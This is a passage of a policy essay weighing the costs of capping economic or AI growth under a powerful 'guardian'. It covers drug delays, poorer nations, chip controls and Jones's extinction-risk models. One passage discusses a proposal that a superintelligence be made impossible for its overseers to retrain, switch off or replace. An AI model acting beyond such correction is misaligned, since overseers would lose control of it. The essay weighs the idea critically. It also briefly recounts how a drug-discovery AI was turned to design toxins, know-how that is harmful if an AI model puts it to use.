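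Even that figure is too high, because it assumes that every patient would get the drug. Stewart and colleagues note that in Ontario, where the government pays, only 24 percent of patients with one common type of advanced lung cancer receive the approved drugs. A narrower study, *Clinical and economic impact of the availability of innovative therapies*, estimates that men in five Latin American countries lost 114,477 years of life because lung cancer drugs were approved late.

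Approving drugs faster can also harm patients, because some drugs turn out to be unsafe. In 1992, the United States began charging drug companies fees to pay for quicker reviews by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which must approve new medicines. In *Assessing the Safety and Efficacy of the FDA*, Philipson, Berndt and colleagues (2005) estimate that the quicker reviews saved the equivalent of 180,000 to 310,000 life-years, and that at most 56,000 were lost to drugs approved in this period and later withdrawn for safety reasons. *Ethics as if Your Life Depended on It*, a polemic against regulatory delay, cites the economist Sam Peltzman's 1973 conclusion that a 1962 law requiring companies to prove that their drugs worked had slowed new medicines without measurably improving safety.

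All these studies cover treatments that exist. A growth cap could also prevent others from ever being developed, and those losses are much harder to count.

### Did the United States ban strep A vaccine trials?

Critics of excessive caution often cite strep A, a bacterium that causes sore throats and, in some people, rheumatic fever and lasting heart damage. It kills about 500,000 people a year. The usual story is that the FDA banned human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s.

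The FDA's 1979 rule against strep A organisms and their derivatives in bacterial vaccines was aimed at products already on sale. FDA's *Revocation of Status of Specific Products; Group A Streptococcus* (2005) describes these as poorly defined mixtures of killed bacteria that companies sold for ailments such as colds, asthma and arthritis. The expert panel behind the rule said explicitly that it was not condemning purified vaccines, which researchers were then testing in people.

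The evidence of danger was weak. Walkinshaw, Wright and colleagues (2023), in *The Streptococcus pyogenes vaccine landscape*, write that the panel relied on a study of 21 children given a partly purified vaccine, two or three of whom developed rheumatic fever. The study had no control group, and every child had a sibling with the disease. *The Path to Group A Streptococcus Vaccines* adds that the children who fell ill had all caught strep A beforehand. In other trials during the 1970s, purified vaccines had prevented up to 89 percent of throat infections with no serious side effects.

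Researchers and funders nevertheless treated the rule as a general ban, and for 25 years nobody reported a strep A vaccine trial. The FDA removed the rule in 2006, conceding that people had "perceived" it to cover vaccines it was never meant for. The rule had not stopped trials, since University of Maryland researchers vaccinated 28 volunteers between 1999 and 2003, while it was still in force, according to Infection Control Today.

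A misunderstood rule probably held the field back, although there was no ban on human trials. Blaming the rule for 25 years of deaths, about 12.5 million, would greatly overstate its effect, because no strep A vaccine has reached the last stage of trials even twenty years after the FDA removed it. Morrison (2026), in *The FDA Could Clear The Path For A Strep A Vaccine*, points to money as another obstacle: strep A research gets about $14 million a year, while HIV research gets $1.5 billion. Most of the people who die of strep A live in poorer countries, where companies expect to earn little.

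This case should worry anyone drafting a growth cap, because even a narrow prohibition can end research that it permits if scientists and their funders can't tell what it covers.

### What AI contributes now

By late 2026, many drugs that AI had helped to design were in human trials, but doctors could not yet prescribe any of them. AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker*, last checked on 18 November, lists no AI-discovered drug with full FDA approval. The closest is zasocitinib, a psoriasis pill on which the FDA should decide in early 2027. Whether it counts as AI-discovered is disputed, because its discoverers combined machine learning with conventional physics simulations. Other AI candidates have failed, one of them in the first phase of trials.

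The benefit is clearer in hurricane forecasting. A Google DeepMind model predicts hurricanes three days ahead about as well as earlier models did two days ahead, according to Agence France-Presse's *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026). That gives people an extra day to prepare or leave.

The most striking results are in mathematics. In November 2026, AI helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had been open since 1859. A month earlier, *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) had refuted two standard assumptions about how quickly computers can solve certain problems. An internal model at the AI company Anthropic had produced the original proof.

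A compute cap at today's level would stop the next generation of models, and with it any discovery that scientists and today's AI could not make without those models. Under the cap, trials of existing drug candidates would continue, forecasters would keep their models, and mathematicians could still use current AI to attack open problems. Human scientists would also continue to make discoveries without AI.

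Any estimate of how much medicine would lose is therefore mostly a guess about future models. The mathematical results are good evidence that AI can do original research. But progress in medicine may well lag far behind progress in mathematics, because mathematicians can check a proof on paper or by computer, while even a drug that looks perfect on a computer has to be tested in people, which takes years.

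Broader caps would do more damage. A freeze on technology would also block drugs that people discovered without AI. A ceiling on income would limit what patients and hospitals could buy, including existing medicines.

### Trials, factories and clinics

A new cancer drug now takes 12 to 15 years to get from discovery to approval, up from eight in the 1960s. *Treatment Access, Health Economics, and the Wave of a Magic Wand* attributes this mainly to the time needed to set up and run clinical trials. Stewart and colleagues agree that testing takes much longer than official review. In 18 of their 27 cases, the FDA approved the drug before researchers had published the results of the final trial.

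Even if clinical trials are the main bottleneck for new drugs, they would delay the deaths from a compute cap without reducing their number. Suppose that trials always take ten years. If a cap stops all drug discovery in 2027, patients in 2037 will be missing a year's worth of new drugs.

If hospitals can test only so many drugs and good candidates are already waiting for trials, extra candidates from better AI will only lengthen the queue, so a cap that prevents them would cause few deaths.

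Better AI could still help by choosing candidates that are more likely to work. AIAIAI.FYI gives the FDA's figures for how many drugs pass each phase of testing:

| Phase | Main question | Length | Share that move on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Is it safe? | Several months | 70% |
| 2 | Does it seem to work? | Up to 2 years | 33% |
| 3 | Is it better than the alternative? | 1 to 4 years | 25–30% |

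Only 6 or 7 percent of drugs that enter trials get through all three phases, based on multiplying the pass rates for each phase. If better predictions raised the phase 2 pass rate from 33 to 50 percent and the other rates held, the same number of drugs entering trials would produce about 50 percent more successes. A compute cap could prevent that gain, which doesn't depend on trials running faster.

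Trials can also speed up. A nurse in England gave the first Covid-19 vaccine outside a trial less than a year after scientists published the virus's genome. Morrison recommends the Australian system, in which researchers can begin early trials once an ethics committee and the host institution agree, without waiting for the national regulator to approve the science. Australia has done this for about three decades with no clear evidence of worse safety. Reforms like this need no extra compute, so governments under a cap could use them to prevent some of the deaths it would otherwise cause.

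After a drug is approved, somebody still has to make it, pay for it and get it to patients. *Unequal Access to Newly Registered Cancer Drugs Leads to Potential Loss* (Uyl-de Groot, Heine and colleagues, 2020) followed 12 cancer drugs in 28 European countries. European approval came an average of 242 days after American approval. Germans could then typically buy the drugs within 17 days, while patients in the slowest country waited more than three years. For two of the drugs, patients lost an estimated 8,600 life-years to Europe's slower approval and about 21,600 because they weren't treated in the first year after approval.

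The same problem occurred on a larger scale with Covid-19 vaccines. By December 2021, 69 percent of people in high-income countries were fully vaccinated, compared with under 4 percent in low-income countries. Watson and colleagues calculate that reaching the World Health Organization's target of 40 percent coverage would have more than doubled the deaths that vaccines prevented in the poorest countries.

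These obstacles make the figures in the first table too high for a compute cap, at least in its early years. Most drugs that will reach patients in the next decade are already in laboratories or trials, and many patients will not get them promptly. But the longer the cap lasts, the smaller this overestimate becomes, because the missing discoveries accumulate and people have more time to clear the other obstacles.

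### Could medical AI be exempt?

One remedy is to exempt medicine from the cap. Exempting specialised models might do little to weaken the guardian. DeepMind's AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins and won its developers a share of a Nobel Prize, took only about 3 × 10²¹ FLOP to train, the research group Epoch AI estimates. MIRI's draft treaty would let anyone train a model with that much compute without approval.

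Newer biological models are larger. Evo 2, which the Arc Institute in California released in 2025, has 40 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and was trained on 9.3 trillion letters of DNA. By the usual rule of six operations per parameter for each letter, training took about 2.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. That is more than twice the level at which MIRI's ban begins, so Evo 2's developers would have needed an exception.

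Such an exception has risks, because knowledge that helps to cure people can also help to kill them. In *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* (2022), Urbina and colleagues showed how little effort it can take to turn a medical tool into one for designing poisons. Their company's AI software for finding new medicines normally penalised molecules that were likely to be toxic. As an experiment, they set it to reward toxicity instead. In less than six hours, it generated 40,000 molecules, including the nerve agent VX and new ones that it predicted would be deadlier. They didn't make any of the molecules, and making a working weapon takes much more than a formula.

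Developers can remove some of the danger, though they may also lose medical value. The Arc Institute left viruses that infect humans, other animals and plants out of Evo 2's training data, which makes the model less useful for designing a plague, but also for designing a vaccine.

A narrower exemption might work better. Research on infectious disease overlaps most with weapons research, but roughly three quarters of deaths in a normal year come from other causes, mainly heart disease, strokes, cancer and lung disease. A guardian could permit large models for those diseases and confine work on dangerous viruses to a few supervised laboratories. The separation would be imperfect, because some gene therapies use modified viruses to carry genes into patients' cells, and anyone designing a drug needs to know what is poisonous.

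The larger difficulty is that much of the hoped-for progress would come from general models that can read the literature, propose hypotheses and plan experiments in any field. A model that can do this for cancer can probably do it for weapons or AI research, which the cap is supposed to restrain. A guardian might run such a model itself and release only the cures, much as Goertzel's AI Nanny is meant to abolish disease. That would be a much larger job than preventing catastrophes and rivals, which was the guardian's only task.

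An exemption would therefore preserve most of what specialised models can offer, but much less of what general models can. It would also have to be very clear, because scientists who feared the guardian might shut down their laboratory could avoid even permitted research, as scientists did with strep A.

### Is delaying a cure a harm?

Suppose a cap delays a cure, and people die who would otherwise have lived. Matthew Barnett, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, regards this as a grave harm to those people and thinks pausing AI could inflict it on billions. If someone stops a cure from arriving and a patient dies of cancer, calling the death a forgone benefit rather than a harm doesn't change the outcome for the patient.

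Critics reply that failing to provide a benefit is not the same as doing harm. A factory that releases a carcinogen harms the people who get cancer, and they can sue it. A scientist who retires a year before she would have found a cure does not harm the patients who die without it, and neither does an official who turns down her grant application. The disease killed those patients, and they had no right to her future work. On this view, saying that regulators who slow AI are harming patients is misleading, because it puts a heavier burden of proof on the regulators than on people who merely decline to help.

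Barnett answers that a cap differs from retirement because it involves force. If a gunman stops a willing and able surgeon from operating, most people would say that the gunman has harmed the patient, even though the disease is what kills her. The philosopher Matthew Hanser discusses cases of this kind in *Killing, Letting Die and Preventing People From Being Saved* (1999), and treats them as different from both killing and letting die.

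A growth cap seems closer to the gunman's case than to the retired scientist's, because the guardian would forcibly prevent other people from looking for cures, including those with the money, skill and wish to do so, rather than just decline to look itself. The comparison is imperfect because the surgeon's patient has an operation waiting, whereas nobody knows which cures a cap would block or whom they would have saved. But uncertainty about who will die does not usually excuse an act that will predictably cause deaths.

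Still, it can be right to stop a rescuer. Suppose an ambulance driver is about to speed through a crowded square to get a patient to hospital. If a police officer blocks the road, the patient may die, but the officer is justified if the driver would probably have killed several bystanders. An AI catastrophe would also kill the patients that faster progress is meant to save. Barnett accepts that his case for speeding up AI depends largely on the risk being low.

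A cap can harm patients without being wrong, but the guardian would owe them strong evidence of the danger and the narrowest cap that would avert it. A limit on the largest general AI models could perhaps meet that standard. A ceiling on income or on all technology would be much harder to defend, since it would also block cures whose discovery endangered nobody.

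## What would a cap do to poorer nations?

The average American produces about $90,000 a year. In a country with one-fiftieth of that output per person, the average person produces $1,800. A growth cap could keep this country poor forever or hardly affect it for decades, depending on what the guardian limits. The table compares three cap designs for two countries that start at this level, one with 30 million people and the other with about 1.46 billion, as many as India.

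| Design | 30 million people | 1.46 billion people |
|---|---|---|
| Worldwide freeze on growth | Gap stays at 50 to 1 | Gap stays at 50 to 1 |
| Ceiling on income per person, at today's frontier | Catches up in 80 years at 5% growth, or 58 years at 7% | The same |
| Ceiling on each nation's total output, at today's American level | The same as with a ceiling on income per person | Stops at about a quarter of American income, after some 50 years at 5% growth |

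Catching up requires 50-fold growth, which at 5 percent a year would take ln 50 / ln 1.05, or 80 years. Few poor countries grow that fast per person. The World Bank's *Global Economic Prospects* (2026) forecasts that total output in low-income countries will grow 5.4 percent in 2026, but their populations grow by more than 2.5 percent a year, which leaves less than 3 percent per person. At 3 percent, catching up would take 132 years.

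### Freezes, ceilings and totals

A freeze would deprive poor people of far more well-being than rich people. With logarithmic utility, closing a 50-to-1 gap with the United States would add as much to a poor person's well-being as almost 200 years of 2 percent growth would add to an American's. When γ is 2, it would add 49 times as much as an American could gain from unlimited growth. A high γ therefore makes a freeze seem less harmful in rich countries but much more harmful in poor ones. It may also make poorer people more willing to accept risk in exchange for growth.

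A worldwide limit on growth rates would do much the same damage. The World Bank forecasts 2026 growth of 2.2 percent in the United States, 6.6 percent in India and 8 percent in Ethiopia. A limit of 2 percent would barely affect Americans, but it would cut India's growth by more than two-thirds and preserve most of the income gap between the two countries.

A ceiling at today's frontier would do poorer nations much less harm. A country growing at 5 percent would reach it in 80 years and then stop growing. With no cap and the frontier growing at 2 percent, the same country would need 135 years to catch up, but by then it would be more than 14 times as rich as Americans are now. During its 80 years of catching up under the ceiling, it would lose only what it would have gained from new inventions elsewhere, such as better vaccines or cheaper solar panels, and from selling to richer customers.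 Those losses could be substantial, but a country this poor can grow for decades by adopting things that already exist.

A cap on total national output would limit income per person most tightly in populous countries. India has more than four times as many people as the United States, so if its total output could only equal America's, its income per person could reach only about a quarter of America's. In 2017, American income per person was nine times India's after adjusting for price differences, according to *The New Era of Unconditional Convergence* (Patel, Sandefur and Subramanian, 2021). On that measure India's total output was already almost half of America's, and an economy in that position would reach the cap after about 11 years of 7 percent growth. China's total output is already higher than America's on the same measure, so China would have to stop growing at once or shrink.

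The cap would hardly affect small countries. Switzerland, with about 9 million people, could become almost 40 times as rich per person as the United States before its total income reached the limit. India could get around the cap by splitting into five countries, each small enough to reach American income per person. The guardian would presumably respond by counting allies together, since five friendly states can pool their resources.

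### Why a guardian would count totals

A cap meant to preserve power tends towards the third design, because a state's ability to build weapons or AI depends mostly on its total resources. A billion people with modest incomes can pay for a bigger weapons programme than five million rich ones. If India reached American income per person, its economy would be more than four times the size of America's today, and a guardian worried about rivals would see India as the largest potential one in history.

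Total output is a crude measure of power. The political scientist Michael Beckley argued in 2018 that it exaggerates the strength of populous poor countries, which must spend much of what they produce on feeding and governing their own people. He suggested multiplying total output by output per person. If a guardian capped this product at the American level, Indians could reach about half of American income, instead of the quarter that a cap on total output would allow. People in populous countries would still have to stay poorer than everyone else.

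A guardian with a large lead can set a more generous cap. If it were a thousand times stronger than its strongest rival, it could let that rival grow fourfold and still be 250 times stronger, so it could adopt the ceiling on income per person. A guardian with a narrow lead could not adopt that ceiling. The fairness of a cap therefore depends partly on how strong the guardian is at the start, so trying to keep the guardian weak could make the cap less fair.

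A compute cap could let poorer countries catch up or keep them behind, depending on what it limits. MIRI's draft treaty sets the same limits on training runs and chip clusters for everyone, so a poor country could eventually use AI as much as a rich one does. Giving every nation the same limit on total compute would hold India to about a quarter as much per person as the United States, because India has about four times as many people.

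### Have poor countries been catching up?

For most of modern history, poorer nations fell further behind richer ones. *Converging to Convergence* (Kremer, Willis and You, 2021) cites an estimate that the ratio between the richest and poorest countries' incomes grew fivefold from 1870 to 1990. Economists had expected the opposite, since poor countries can copy technology that others had to invent, and extra machines add more to output where machines are scarce.

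Poorer countries seem to have started catching up in the 1990s. Patel and colleagues found that they have on average grown faster than richer ones since about the middle of that decade. Americans had 17 times the income of Indians in 1950 and almost 30 times in 1990, but the ratio has since fallen to nine. The economies of 42 percent of low-income countries shrank in the 1980s, compared with 16 percent in the 2000s and 2010s. Kremer and colleagues measured a similar shift, from divergence of 0.5 percent a year between 1985 and 1995 to convergence of 0.7 percent a year between 2005 and 2015. Part of this shift came from slower growth in rich countries.

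The process is slow even by optimistic estimates. Patel and colleagues calculated that, at the pace since 2000, the average developing country would need about 170 years to close half the gap between its current income and the level it is heading for. Kremer and colleagues warned that the trend might be temporary.

Later work has been more sceptical.

- *(In)stability in the Dynamics of the Cross-Country Distribution of Income Per Capita* (2025) attributes the catching up to middle- and high-income countries. Low-income countries showed no improvement relative to the average between 1970 and 2019.
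- Imam (2026), in *Convergence from Above*, estimates that close to a third of the measured convergence since 1960 came from countries near the top falling back.
- *The Output Convergence Debate Revisited* (2026) rejects the conclusion that poor countries now catch up regardless of their circumstances.

Patel, Sandefur and Subramanian titled their follow-up essay *We Were Wrong About Convergence* (2026). Poorer countries have also done badly since the pandemic. The World Bank expects developing countries other than China and India to lose nearly a decade of progress towards rich-country incomes, and Fortune (2026) reports that almost half of developing economies have failed to narrow the gap since 2019.

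A freeze would interrupt rapid catching up in India and some other countries, most of which are not among the very poorest. It is doubtful that the poorest countries have begun to catch up, so a freeze would mainly remove their hope of doing so. But they would still lose a great deal, because a country can grow without catching up. If it only keeps pace with 2 percent annual growth at the frontier, it will be about seven times as rich in a century, and a freeze would prevent that growth.

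A compute cap might hurt the poorest countries less than richer ones at first. Axios' *Poorest countries aren't set up to benefit from AI productivity* (2026) describes a World Bank finding that debt and weak investment leave them little capacity to build the infrastructure and skills that AI requires. They could spend years getting more out of existing models. But in *Three trends that could unlock a golden decade for developing economies*, the bank's chief economist lists AI alongside clean energy and regional trade. If that is right, a long cap on AI would remove one of poorer countries' better chances to develop in the 2030s.

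### The non-proliferation bargain

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970, is the closest precedent for a lasting division between countries that may have a decisive technology and countries that may not. It recognises five nuclear-weapon states, the ones that exploded a nuclear device before 1967: the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China. All other members promise never to acquire nuclear weapons, and they accept inspections. In return they get a right to peaceful nuclear technology and a promise that members will negotiate in good faith towards disarmament.

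Critics say the treaty entrenched a world of haves and have-nots. China tested its first bomb in 1964 and qualified as a nuclear-weapon state. India tested its first device in 1974, seven years after the cutoff, and has never joined. The Indian politician Jaswant Singh called the system "nuclear apartheid" in 1998. The promise of disarmament had no deadline, and after the members extended the treaty indefinitely in 1995, those without nuclear weapons could no longer threaten to let it lapse. The five recognised powers all still have nuclear weapons.

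The treaty's defenders can point out that it probably helped to limit the spread of nuclear weapons. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have them in the 1970s, and today nine do. Countries without the bomb also benefit when their neighbours don't have it. The United States and Russia have cut their arsenals by more than 80 percent since the 1980s, though mostly through treaties with each other.

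A growth cap would be a much worse bargain for the have-nots than giving up nuclear weapons. Germany, Japan and South Korea gave up nuclear weapons and became rich anyway, because the weapons contribute nothing to ordinary prosperity. A country that accepted a ceiling on its wealth would give up prosperity itself. A narrow ban on training the most powerful AI models is more like the nuclear case, particularly if it also binds the haves. MIRI's draft would prohibit the United States and China from training such models too, although the two would start with most of the chips and each would have a veto.

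The date when the cap takes effect also matters. A country that industrialised in 1900 would already be rich by then, while one that began in 2020 would still be poor and, under a freeze, would stay poor because it started late.

### Kicking away the ladder

In *Kicking Away the Ladder* (2002), the economist Ha-Joon Chang argued more broadly that rich countries deny latecomers the policies they themselves used while they were developing. Britain protected its manufacturers for more than a century before it turned to free trade. The United States had tariffs of roughly 35 to 50 percent on manufactured imports for much of the period from 1820 to 1945. Several European countries long had weak patent laws, or none, which let their firms copy foreign inventions. Chang said that rich countries now press poor ones to open their markets and respect foreign patents.

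Douglas Irwin, a historian of trade policy, objected that Chang studied only countries that had succeeded. Others may have used the same policies, perhaps more intensively, and stayed poor. The United States also had a huge internal market and many immigrants, so it may have grown despite its tariffs. The economist Réka Juhász provided better evidence for Chang in 2018, when she showed that French regions more sheltered from British competition during the Napoleonic Wars adopted mechanised cotton spinning faster. Her result suggests that temporary protection can help an industry get started, but it doesn't show whether governments usually protect the right industries and stop in time.

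The Council on Foreign Relations' *The End of Convergence* argues that Japan, South Korea and Taiwan caught up partly because the United States gave them protection, technology and access to its markets, and largely tolerated their trade barriers and industrial subsidies. The United States did this because their success served its interests in the Cold War. A guardian whose task is to prevent rivals would instead have an interest in holding back fast-growing countries, at least large ones.

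A freeze would keep poor countries from getting rich whether or not Chang is right about tariffs. His critics think these countries can get rich by better means than protection, but a freeze would stop those means from working too.

### American limits on AI chips

In October 2022, the United States began restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China, and it has since extended the limits, with some reversals. In January 2025, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have divided all countries into tiers with different access to chips. After protests from industry and allied governments, the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule.

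Chinese companies could still rent American chips in other countries until a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 blocked much of this. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that exporters now need a licence if they know their chips will go into a data center providing "significant" compute to companies headquartered in China and certain other countries. The threshold is equivalent to roughly 760 H100s per data center or group of linked data centers.

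The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because chips sent there might end up in China. Buyers headquartered in the United States can qualify for an exclusion. An Indonesian company in Jakarta therefore faces a restriction that an American company there may avoid, although nobody has accused Indonesia of trying to overtake the United States. A guardian's cap would probably affect bystanders similarly, because chips and money can move through almost any country.

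The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says the official aim is to prevent companies from using foreign data centers to get around existing restrictions. It says the United States still wants the world to adopt American technology for legitimate business. Morrison Foerster describes the larger purpose as limiting the compute that Chinese companies can use for military and civilian frontier AI.

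The reported effects on Chinese laboratories so far are delays of months. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026) cites people familiar with the companies as saying that Z.AI had missed its November target for a new flagship model, which might now appear in early 2027 or later. Moonshot AI expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all access to overseas compute. The headline of Ahmed's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (2026) puts the possible lag behind competitors at up to nine months.

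It is hard to know how much of this is due to chips. American companies have also made it harder to distil their models, which means training a new model on the answers of a stronger one. One of the sources blamed this for part of Z.AI's delay. Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026) notes that distillation could undercut the chip limits. Chinese engineers have also adapted. Z.AI says a new design lets its latest model, which has 750 billion parameters, match models about three or four times as large.

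These controls apply to total capacity, as the third design would. The threshold is the same however many customers the Chinese company renting the chips has. China's income per person is still far below America's, but its size makes it a rival. The losses may also spread to other countries, because Chinese companies have developed competitive models at much lower cost. Customers in poor countries have the most to gain from cheap models.

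### Cures, cash and compute quotas

A guardian could try to compensate poorer nations. Finished products with little military use, such as malaria vaccines, hardier crops or better batteries, are probably the safest things to give away. A guardian that ran advanced AI itself could produce many of these, though it would no longer be a minimal guardian.

Money is more flexible, and modest sums would help the poorest countries a great deal. Low-income countries have roughly 700 million people and produce only about half a percent of world output. One percent of high-income countries' output, around $700 billion a year, would give each of those people about $1,000 and more than double their average income. Their combined economies would still be tiny, so the guardian could pay for this with little fear of creating a rival.

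Doubling India's income through transfers would be harder. It would take about $4 trillion a year, or about 6 percent of high-income countries' output, and it would strengthen one of the few countries that could plausibly challenge the guardian. Restricting the money to schools and hospitals would do little to prevent this, since the Indian government could move its own money from schools to weapons. The guardian would therefore find it easiest to be generous to small, weak countries.

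A freeze would also make transfers more painful for the countries giving them. An economy growing at 2 percent can give up 1 percent of its output, or half a year's growth, and still be richer the next year. Without growth, the same transfer would leave the givers poorer than before for as long as it continued.

Per-person compute quotas are a fairer way to divide a limited amount of AI. If the guardian capped the world's compute and gave everyone an equal share, India would get about 18 percent and the United States 4 percent. Countries that could not yet use their quotas could earn money by leasing them to others.

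Equal shares per person are a problem because they create very large national totals. If the quota were one H100 for every thousand people, India would have 1.46 million of them. Working together at 40 percent of their top speed, these chips could perform 10²⁴ operations, the threshold for MIRI's ban on training, in about half an hour.

The guardian could avoid this by giving people a right to use compute without letting their governments possess it. The chips would sit in monitored data centers that run approved models, and an Indian farmer or doctor would have the same allowance as an American one. This seems the most promising remedy, since it separates everyday benefits from the ability to build a rival AI. But India would depend on whoever controls the data centers.

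### Could recipients rely on the guardian?

Countries have reason to be wary of promises from richer or more powerful ones. In 2009, rich countries promised poor ones $100 billion a year in climate finance by 2020, but reached that sum two years late. Ukraine gave up the nuclear weapons on its territory in 1994 in return for security assurances from Russia, the United States and Britain, but Russia seized Crimea twenty years later. A guardian with a monopoly on decisive power would be even harder to hold to its word, because nobody could punish it.

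Forethought has considered a similar problem in a plan for "middle powers" such as Britain, Japan and South Korea, which might fall far behind an American superintelligence. It suggests they use their present leverage, including their role in making chips, to secure access to frontier AI. They could enforce the deal with a kill switch that lets them destroy American data centers if the United States cuts them off. As a backup, they could demand that the superintelligence refuse to help anyone crush them.

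The second promise is very hard to make binding. The United States would have to be unable to retrain, switch off or replace the AI, which would mean permanently handing military and political power to a machine. Outsiders could not verify this by inspecting a single training run. Forethought compares verifying it to judging who would win a civil war.

Most poor countries lack the leverage to make demands. The Netherlands and Taiwan supply machines and chips that the leading AI companies can't easily replace, but Chad and Malawi have nothing comparable to withhold. Their best chance might be to bargain as a group before the cap begins, while the guardian's founders still want their consent. A kill switch would defeat the purpose of a protective monopoly, because anyone who could disable the guardian would share its decisive power.

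If the guardian is a machine, its designers could build benefit-sharing into its goals, so payments would not depend on the goodwill of later governments. That would be worth more than a treaty promise, provided the machine worked as intended. Recipients would still have to trust the designers, who would probably come from the richest countries.

Poor countries could rely most on benefits that the guardian cannot take back. Once the guardian publishes the recipe for a vaccine, anyone with a suitable factory can make the vaccine forever, whereas access to a data center can end overnight. Because publication is permanent, the guardian would be reluctant to publish anything a rival could turn into power, such as a powerful general AI model or a better way to make chips. For those technologies, poor countries would probably have to accept access that the guardian could withdraw.

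## How much extinction risk would justify stopping growth?

The break-even risk of a growth cap is the probability of catastrophe the cap must remove for its benefits to equal its costs. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the economist Charles Jones built two small models that can be used to calculate it. He supposes that AI could raise growth to 10 percent a year but might also kill everyone, and works out how much of that risk is worth accepting. The models are useful mainly for identifying the assumptions that decide the answer. Jones does not claim to settle whether to stop AI, because nobody knows how large the danger is.

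### How long to run a dangerous AI

In the first model, people can run an advanced AI for as long as they like and then switch it off. While it runs, consumption grows at rate g, and each year there is a chance δ (delta) that the AI kills everyone. For simplicity, Jones assumes that all the growth and danger arrive at once. After T years' worth of AI, humanity survives with probability e^(−δT), and the survivors consume e^(gT) times today's amount forever.

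Running the AI slightly longer puts a share δ of people's whole well-being, u(c), at risk. It also brings extra consumption worth g·c·u′(c), where u′(c) is the value of one more unit of consumption. Dividing both by c·u′(c) converts them into years of consumption, and it is then worth continuing as long as

**v(c) < g/δ**, where v(c) = u(c) / (c·u′(c))

Here v(c) is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. American agencies value a life at around $10 million, which comes to $250,000 a year for a 40-year-old with 40 years left. Consumption per person is about $40,000 in Jones's figures, so v is roughly 6.

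If the AI brings 10 percent growth and a 1 percent yearly risk of extinction, the ratio of growth to risk, g/δ, is 10. People should therefore switch it on and leave it on until they are so rich that v, the value of a year of life measured in years of consumption, reaches 10. How much richer they must become depends on γ, the curvature of utility. When γ is 1, v equals 6 + ln c, so consumption c has to grow 55-fold. When γ is 2, v equals 7c − 1, so consumption has to grow by 57 percent.

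| γ | Years of AI use | Consumption multiplied by | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 | 2% |

At a yearly risk of 2 percent, g/δ is only 5. A year of life is already worth more than that, so people should stop at once, whatever γ is. Jones says he made up both risk figures. With logarithmic utility, raising the yearly risk from 1 to 2 percent cuts the optimal time using AI from 40 years to none, and no one can estimate the danger nearly that precisely.

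### A single gamble

In the second model, people either adopt the AI permanently or never adopt it. All the danger comes at the moment of adoption, when everyone dies with probability δ. If they survive, growth rises permanently from 2 to 10 percent a year.

Let U be the well-being of everyone over all future years, with later years discounted. Adopting the AI is worthwhile if (1 − δ) × U(with AI) is greater than U(without AI). The highest acceptable risk makes the two equal:

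**δ\* = 1 − U(without AI) / U(with AI)**

When γ is 2, a person's well-being in a given year is 7 − 1/c, with today's consumption set to 1. It is 6 now and can never exceed 7. Adding it up over time gives

U = 7/r − 1/(r + g)

where r is the discount rate after allowing for births and deaths. Jones sets r at 2 percent. Half of that is a yearly death rate of 1 percent, and the other half is the ordinary discount rate minus the birth rate. Without AI, U is 350 − 25, or 325. With AI it is 350 − 8.3, or 341.7, so the highest acceptable risk is 4.9 percent. Even if AI made consumption infinite overnight, U would only be 350, and the acceptable risk would be 7.1 percent.

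Jones's cutoffs for other cases are:

| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth, mortality halved | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption, mortality halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35.0% | 57.2% | 93.4% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

When γ is 2, the cutoffs for wealth alone are low because the average American already has six of the seven units of well-being that consumption could ever provide. More wealth can add at most one unit, while extinction would take away all six. When γ is 1 (logarithmic utility) or less, well-being has no upper limit, so infinite consumption would justify any risk short of certain death, a conclusion Jones finds unappealing.

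### Why longer life changes the answer

An AI that could raise growth to 10 percent might well cure diseases too. Jones supposes that the AI halves the death rate to 0.5 percent a year, which in his model doubles life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. This lowers r to 1.5 percent and raises U to 458, and the acceptable risk increases from 4.9 to 29 percent.

Additional wealth improves each year of life by less and less. Longer life adds whole years, each worth between six and seven units, and years of life are what extinction would destroy. In the first model, survival depends only on the sum of the yearly risks of extinction and ordinary death, so an AI that added 0.3 percentage points of extinction risk but removed 0.5 points of disease risk would make each person safer.

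Halving mortality lengthens life far more in Jones's model than it would in reality. The model gives people the same risk of death at every age, so halving that risk doubles their lifespan, whereas in reality it would add only about eight years. If AI added eight years to the model's 100-year lifespan, Jones's formula would put the cutoff for acceptable extinction risk at about 8.5 percent instead of 29 percent. Only treatments that slowed ageing could justify the 29 percent cutoff.

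### The break-even risk for a growth cap

Jones compares an AI boom with ordinary growth, but a permanent ceiling would end ordinary growth as well. He did not apply his formula to growth caps, so the next table's figures are new calculations using his values and a γ of 2. Under a permanent ceiling, well-being stays at 6 a year, for a total of 6/0.02, or 300. The break-even risk is 1 − 300/U, where U is the total without the cap. The other two rows use the same method for the milder caps considered earlier.

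| Cap | Forgoes 2% growth | Forgoes 10% growth | Forgoes 10% growth and halved mortality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten-year delay | 1.4% | 2.2% | 6.3% |
| Growth limited to 1% | 2.6% | 7.3% | 30.9% |
| Permanent ceiling | 7.7% | 12.2% | 34.5% |

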